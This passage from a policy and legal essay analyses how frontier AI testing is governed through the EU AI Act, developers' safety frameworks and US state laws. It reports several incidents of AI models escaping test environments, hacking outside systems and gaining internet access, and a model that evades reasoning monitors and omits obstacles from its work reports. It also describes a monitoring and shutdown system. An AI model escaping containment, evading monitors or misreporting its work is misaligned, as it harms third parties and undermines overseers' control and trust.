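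In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

The chairs of the drafting groups anticipated some of this in 2025. They asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and to publish guidance in between. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and complained that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier.

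The Commission has since gained some expertise. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

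The objection is serious but somewhat overstated, because a signatory has to record why it chose a particular method and hand over that record on request. Zurn needed a long lawsuit to see how Alexion had estimated technical risk, whereas the AI Office can ask. How well the Office can use the answer depends on whether it has staff who can recognise a weak test. This will probably be easiest in cyber-security, where AISI and others publish demanding tests. It will be harder in fields where the good tests are private, as may often be true of biological weapons, since publishing a test could help an attacker. The AI Office can enforce the numerical requirements, such as the five samples and the six-monthly update, without settling what the state of the art is.

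### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Unlike a licensee suing for damages, the Commission does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

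The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. When the Commission tests a model, it can ask for the source code, the model's parameters and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. It can also appoint outside experts, after reviewing their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

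The Commission has one power that comes close to licensing. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A skipped evaluation could in principle be such a breach.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information". They went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as legally binding, with the full scale of fines for a developer that ignores one or answers misleadingly. It also reports that the 30-odd companies were the ones the Office asked about copyright and training data. The Office sent separate questions about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release to developers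 the Commission has not named. It may therefore have questioned far fewer companies about testing.

Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the Office about its developer. A complaint can't win them compensation, but it gives them a way to start an inquiry, which outsiders to a private licence don't have.

The Commission could ask about several incidents disclosed that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the Anthropic incidents to an error at Irregular, its outside testing partner, which left the model with real internet access. Independent evaluators provide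 a check on developers, but models can also escape from the evaluators' systems. The code requires outside evaluators to have proper information security, which may not include the ability to contain a model.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents, and it later sent more questions. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had replied by 24 November.

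Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine or a restriction on either company.

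The companies may first argue that the Act did not apply. Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

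On that view, a developer with poor containment breaches nothing until a model escapes. This is a problem for an evaluation duty, because testers remove a model's safeguards and try to draw out its most dangerous abilities. The code commits signatories to assessing risks during development, but it is only a means of complying with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to choose between these two views.

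## Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

A developer that signs the European code must write a safety framework, its own policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Developers published such policies before any law required them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September.

Unlike a nuclear operator or a party to a contract, a developer can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes. Several developers have done so, and many of the older versions are still public, so these documents are the best available evidence of how safety commitments drift over time and how competition erodes them.

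### What the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that the company states the most risk it will accept. A framework that doesn't address a criterion gets 0 per cent, a bare mention gets 10, and fuller treatment gets 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100. Saying that the company "may consider" a measure scores lower than committing to it. The criteria carry different weights and fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks, and governance. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them all.

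The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34, followed by OpenAI with 33, while Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54 per cent, three times the median, by adopting the highest-scoring existing commitments on each criterion.

The scale measures how close a company comes to an ideal that Stelling and colleagues themselves call aspirational, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that the company controls 18 per cent of its risk. The scale also records only whether a promise exists, so a company gets credit for a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. SaferAI, the group behind the study, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

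The scores on testing are more useful to a drafter than the totals. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for considering how fine-tuning and other later improvements could make a model more capable. None scored above 25 per cent for letting outsiders vet its test protocols. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and nine scored zero for promising to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. The European code at least partly covers these last two points, filling gaps that the companies had left.

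A peer benchmark requiring "what other developers promise" could mean the median framework (18 per cent), the best single framework (34 per cent) or the best practice on each point (54 per cent). The last is the most demanding, but a developer could fairly object that no company meets it.

### Whether developers keep their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included having both staff and outsiders attack the companies' models to find weaknesses. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found the wording too loose to judge directly, so they divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept its promise. The average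 score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights (a model's parameters) from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they don't prove that companies broke half their promises. The companies had mostly not agreed to publish evidence, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. But any outside enforcer would have had the same difficulty telling whether the companies had kept their commitments.

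The commitments were also too narrow. As first written, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without ever having to test them. For the companies that signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. This standard was stricter because it applied to every company that improved on its own models.

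Anthropic has published some of its own lapses. Its first framework required it to evaluate its models every three months, and in October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late. Such a short delay counted as a breach only because the commitment was precise. Some of the tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, which was probably correct. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed elicitation. That is a sensible reason, but the change also halved the required frequency of testing.

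METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies typically promise to test models before deployment, during training and after deployment. A promise to test "before deployment" does not specify how long the testing must last. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

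xAI offers a plainer case. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber-attack. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published the month after the release.

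### How the wording changed

Google DeepMind's framework shows how a promise can weaken through small edits. Stelling and colleagues compared version 2.0 with version 3.0:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One threshold, without them |
| Speeding up AI research | A substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over 2020–2024 rates | A substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
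| Safety case after release | Google DeepMind "will" update it | Google DeepMind "may" update it if it thinks this necessary |
| Who oversees the decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

An outsider with the right data could have checked whether a model had doubled the pace of research, but under the newer wording, two competent readers could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold. xAI made similar edits between February and August 2025, changing "would" to "may" in several places and dropping a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

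Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might improve its practice while simplifying its public text, or discover that an old threshold was badly chosen. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so an outsider can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened its commitments.

OpenAI promised in its early framework a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but later removed that promise. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

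Some revisions remove a requirement for a good reason. Anthropic's 2023 framework specified certain evaluations in advance. The most accurate tests were changing too often for Anthropic's board to approve them beforehand, so the 2024 version instead required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The change avoided the problem of a licence that names only Cybench and moved the duty closer to a British safety case, although Anthropic still judged its own case.

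### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company was committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place.

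Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Keeping the risk from the most capable models low now falls largely under the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

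Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, but the US federal government had not. Some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

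The remaining reason is competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Version 3.0 still obliges Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for all its public models and for any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Anthropic does not have to publish a new report with each release, but if a new model is significantly more capable, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about rivals' risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

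Anthropic's framework requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model might be able to take over a defended network long before it met that definition. Anthropic strengthened the review rules slightly in April by giving the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewer.

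One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called Anthropic's move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that the company could have written the condition into the policy from the start. The criticism is mostly fair, though the 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, so the old promise was weaker than its opening summary suggested. Anthropic also explained the rewrite at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained edits by Google DeepMind and xAI.

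Anthropic published eight versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and May 2026. If a licence requires a developer to follow "its framework", the developer can change its own duty while the licence is in force, so the drafter needs to specify which version applies and who must agree to a weaker one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let developers change their promises in response to what competitors do. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* describes the clause that OpenAI added in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues quote the clauses from the other frameworks.

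| Framework | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections | OpenAI may adjust its own safety standards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models | This can help to justify deployment |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Competitors lack equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic's model would add little risk | Anthropic may lower the safeguards it requires |
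| Meta | Other means of carrying out the threat already exist | The model does not reach the threshold |

These clauses mainly affect safeguards and release decisions, so a developer could invoke one and still run every test it had promised. The results would then have little effect on its decision. For example, it might find that its model can take over a defended network, then release the model with weak safeguards because a rival had already done so.

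Clauses that let a developer lower its safety standards if a rival has done so depend on information that the developer doesn't have. Companies can read each other's published frameworks but can rarely inspect each other's safeguards. If one developer wrongly believes that a rival has weakened its safeguards, it may lower its own standards. The rival can then invoke its own clause in response to a real reduction.

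Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the 2025 clause with promises for specified situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but will not necessarily delay.

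The most likely situation is probably that several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Neither of the promises to delay applies then. The promise to match competitors requires strong evidence about every one of them, so a single careless company is enough to stop it from applying. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not require it to pause.

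The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. This concern is valid, but clauses that tie a developer's safeguards to those of its competitors can let standards fall even when no company wants them to.

### A model of erosion

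A simple calculation shows how such a fall could happen. Suppose that five developers spend 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 person-weeks testing each new model. A licence requires each to spend at least 90 per cent of the previous round's median, and every developer does only the minimum. No real framework contains this rule, but a drafter might well require testing "not materially less than" that of comparable developers, and a regulator might treat a 10 per cent shortfall as immaterial.

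The median at the start is 60, so everyone spends 54 person-weeks in the first round. The clause appears to work at first, because the two weakest developers have to increase their testing from 40 and 20 to 54. But 54 is now the median, so the next duty is 48.6. After *n* rounds, the duty is 60 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Round | Person-weeks required | With a fixed floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 50 |
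| 3 | 43.7 | 50 |
| 4 | 39.4 | 50 |
| 5 | 35.4 | 50 |

By the eleventh round, every developer would be testing less than any of them did at the start, even though they had always complied. If the licence set a floor, requiring 50 person-weeks or 90 per cent of the median, whichever is greater, the decline would stop in the second round.

The duty falls because the figure is 90 per cent. At 100 per cent it would stay at 60, and at 110 per cent it would rise to about 97 after five rounds.

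The assumption that everyone does the minimum matters just as much. If the two strongest developers keep spending 100 and 80 while the other three do the minimum, the duty falls exactly as before, because those three determine the median. If the developer that started at 60 also refuses to cut, the median stays at 60 and the duty stays at 54. The choice of average matters too. If the clause used the mean and only the two strongest developers kept up their spending, the duty would rise towards about 70.

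The model also treats a person-week as a constant amount of testing. If a thorough evaluation required 20 per cent more work each round, 50 person-weeks in round five would achieve only what about 20 did at the start. The floor would then have stopped competitive erosion but not drift. Better automated testing would have the opposite effect by making each person-week achieve more.

### The pauses of 2026

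OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence that developers sometimes do more than the minimum. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July escape and the attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed the work in stages.

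On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a separate unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber-attack in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed this. It describes a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

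On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent.

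The company also changed how it monitors tests. It had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use, which it considered the riskiest activities, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The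 monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI changed its practice faster than its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company was still working on a framework for this, and described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November it was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's safety advisory group "may" review these decisions. Under a licence that requires a developer to follow its published framework,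 the developer can drop a stricter practice without breaching the licence, unless it has already written that practice into the framework.

There is also some doubt about who does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

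A second escape followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI withdrew the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of the month. OpenAI has since said it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

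OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to stop. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI therefore did more than its competitor when it could have argued for doing less. OpenAI's framework also included the Critical threshold before Astra reached it, so the written threshold probably had some effect on what the company did.

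The effect of OpenAI's safety framework is hard to judge, because the pauses came after embarrassing escapes that had put the company under public scrutiny. OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. In August, some Astra training and evaluation that met the new security rules was continuing while other work stayed on hold.

By 21 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. The new model was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Still, withholding one model did not ensure that the next would be easier to monitor.

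### Whether one developer should hold back alone

Anthropic's argument about competition is strongest for long pauses. If a careful developer paused for a year and a careless one didn't, customers and researchers might move to the careless one, which could then build the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards. Two weeks or 11 days is too short to test this argument.

The argument is much weaker when applied to testing. An evaluation takes staff time and computing power, but it does not oblige the developer to stop, and the developer can use the results to warn governments and other companies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is consistent with this distinction, since Anthropic must publish its Risk Reports whatever its competitors do, while its promises to delay depend on what those competitors do.

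Every developer can also believe that it is the most careful. If five companies each continue because they think stopping would give the lead to a less careful rival, none of them stops, and at most one of them is right about being the most careful. Outsiders cannot easily tell which. Version 3.0 requires board and Trust approval, so Anthropic must examine the argument before relying on it, but the people examining it are still Anthropic's own.

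A safety commitment that one company makes alone can expose that company, but it can also raise the standard for others. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and says that the principles behind such policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the EU.

A private licence that binds one developer leaves the competitive problem in place, because that developer's rivals can ignore the licence. Most of the problem goes away if a law binds every developer in the market, though competition with developers abroad remains.

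## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature has passed two AI safety bills that cover every large developer. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. None of these laws creates a licence in the strict sense, because developers do not need the state's permission to train or release a model.

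### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training, ten times the European threshold. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

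Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, new tools or the removal of safeguards. A developer that tested only the version with all its safeguards on would have found this hard to explain.

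Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill did not define reasonable care but gave courts four "relevant but not conclusive" factors to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability to a customer in return for access to a model, so a private licence could not have removed the duty.

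Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of a threshold based on training cost, but it has little bearing on whether reasonable care is a workable standard.

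### The tugs without radios

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for injuries they cause carelessly. The classic American decision on how this standard relates to industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had forecast the storm and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers, so their masters did not hear the forecast.

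Most tug owners at the time did not supply radios, so the owner of these tugs could say that it had followed industry practice. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts must make the final decision. Radios were cheap and reliable by then, and one towing company had already fitted them. Hand thought that where some had seen the need for a device, "they were right, and the others too slack".

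A developer that skipped proper elicitation could therefore not escape liability by showing that its rivals skipped it too. A plaintiff could also use the practices of more careful companies as evidence against the rest. METR found that seven of twelve companies had committed to full elicitation, a much larger share than that of tug owners who had radios.

SB 1047 applied the same rule to AI, making comparison with other developers relevant but not conclusive. This is better than a clause that makes peers' practice the whole duty. The Alexion contract had such a clause, so if similar companies had all become careless, the buyer could have become careless too. Under Hand's approach, a judge can hold a company to a higher standard than its industry's usual practice, but only if somebody sues and there is evidence that a better method was available.

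That evidence was unusually good in Hand's case, because other tugs had received the forecast and reached shelter, which showed what a radio would have achieved. A developer that skipped an AI evaluation will often be able to argue that the test might have found nothing.

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the accident *P* multiplied by the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. Suppose a cyber evaluation costs $2 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a loss of $1 billion. The expected benefit is $1 million, so under the formula a reasonable developer could skip the evaluation. If a British regulator applied its disproportion test with a factor of ten, the developer would have to spend up to $10 million,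 so the evaluation would be compulsory.

American judges seldom make this calculation explicitly, and juries can weigh the facts more loosely. But the example shows that "reasonable care" can be much weaker than "so far as is reasonably practicable", even though the two phrases sound similar. Both standards are also hard to apply when nobody can estimate *P*.

### What SB 53 requires instead

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and counts computing used in any later fine-tuning towards it. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.

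A developer is legally bound to follow its framework, but the law requires very little of the framework's description of its approach to outside evaluation. The developer could truthfully write that it uses outside evaluators when it chooses to. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part, but it could meet the last requirement by reporting that none did.

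Suppose a developer's framework promises ten attempts on a simulated network before every release, and its logs show that it made five. The state needs only the framework and the logs to prove a breach of SB 53. It does not have to prove that five attempts were too few, call experts on elicitation, or show that anyone was harmed. Under a pure duty of reasonable care, the developer would argue that five attempts were sensible and that a rival made only three, and the court would have to decide whether five were enough.

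But if the framework says that the developer "may" run the test, or will run "appropriate" tests, the same logs cannot show a breach. A company therefore risks a penalty only when its promises are precise. Under SB 53, a developer that missed its own deadline by three days, as Anthropic once did, could be fined an amount that depends on the severity of the breach, so a company lawyer would probably advise against setting deadlines.

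Like SB 53, SB 1047 would have required the developer to carry out its protocol as written, so the two are less opposed than the public argument about them suggested. But SB 1047 also required the protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 dropped that requirement. A drafter who wants the advantages of SB 53 could restore it without reviving the rest of SB 1047.

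A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. An unexplained edit like Google DeepMind's removal of its numerical benchmarks would now break the law. However, SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, and nobody has to approve it. A developer could also release a model under a weakened framework up to 30 days before publishing the new text.

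SB 53 defines release more carefully than the Microsoft–OpenAI announcements. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so giving a model to a licensee counts as deployment, even if the public cannot yet use it. The definition makes an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The case for treating a limited trial like Bing's in India as an evaluation seems weak, because the people using the search engine were not there to test it.

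### Whether a published promise raises the standard of care

SB 53 does not let injured people sue for a breach, and only the Attorney General can seek its penalties. But it leaves other law in place, including the ordinary duty of care in section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited when it analysed an early version of SB 1047. Frameworks might therefore matter most in lawsuits brought under other law, such as negligence claims.

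If a developer promised a test in its published framework and then skipped it, a plaintiff could use the promise as evidence that the developer itself thought the test sensible and affordable. If most large developers promised the same test, a court might regard it as industry custom, which *The T.J. Hooper* allows as evidence of what is reasonable. The legislature also wrote in SB 53 that publishing frameworks had become "an industry best practice", and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

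California also has a more direct rule in section 669 of its Evidence Code. A court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute, the breach caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks SB 53, so a victim could argue that the developer must prove it took care. That would reverse the burden of proof that the Cephalon sellers failed to meet.

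The argument is sound but incomplete. Negligence law provides no remedy for a skipped test until somebody is harmed. The victim must then show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on the result. If a criminal used the model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, the kind most cyber-attack victims suffer.

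Judges in many states accept a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because they do not want to punish a company for setting itself strict rules. If judges treated every promise as binding, developers would promise less. SB 53 may already have this effect, and liability in private lawsuits would add to it. A weak framework could even help a defendant, who could point out that it had published its methods, followed them exactly and done as much as its competitors. The victim could still give Hand's answer, that the competitors may all be too lax, but would have to prove it.

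### New York's changes and the Illinois audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a form closer to California's SB 1047 than to SB 53. That version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

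The final version of New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. New York is also setting up an office for large AI developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office may in time give the state a group of officials whose main job is to read developers' frameworks and judge their quality, which California has so far lacked.

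Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that large developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor can catch breaches that the public would never see, since outsiders can read a developer's framework but not its test logs. The audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor compares those logs with. An auditor who checks them against the developer's own framework can report that the developer made five attempts when it had promised ten. But if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has little to report, and a clean audit may make a weak framework look better than it is.

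SB 1047's audit clause was unusually full, which makes it a good benchmark for similar laws. Auditors would have assessed what the developer had done to comply with all its duties, including reasonable care, and listed each failure. They would also have examined its internal controls, in particular whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real authority. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report. Auditors would have had access to unredacted documents, and the Attorney General could have obtained their full report on request. The public would have received a version from which the developer could remove trade secrets, legally confidential information and anything that endangered public safety.

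SB 1047 would have barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. An auditor who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly could have been fined up to $10 million for a group of related violations. An audit firm might earn far less than that from a client, so the threat would have been serious.

The California Legislature's 2024 bill was less precise about auditor independence than the European code is. Under the bill, the developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, and a state agency would have written the detailed rules later. The European code also lets the developer choose its evaluator, but it specifies the ways in which the evaluator must be independent.

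A yearly audit is also slow for this technology. At the growth rate that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task that models can complete increases almost sixfold between audits. A developer may release several models in that time. Audits can deter companies from testing poorly and expose those that did, but a dangerous model could be on sale for months before an auditor examined how the company had tested it. A licence that relies on audits still needs a separate rule about what the developer must do before release.

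### Letting private bodies do the checking

California has since turned to outside assessors as well. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

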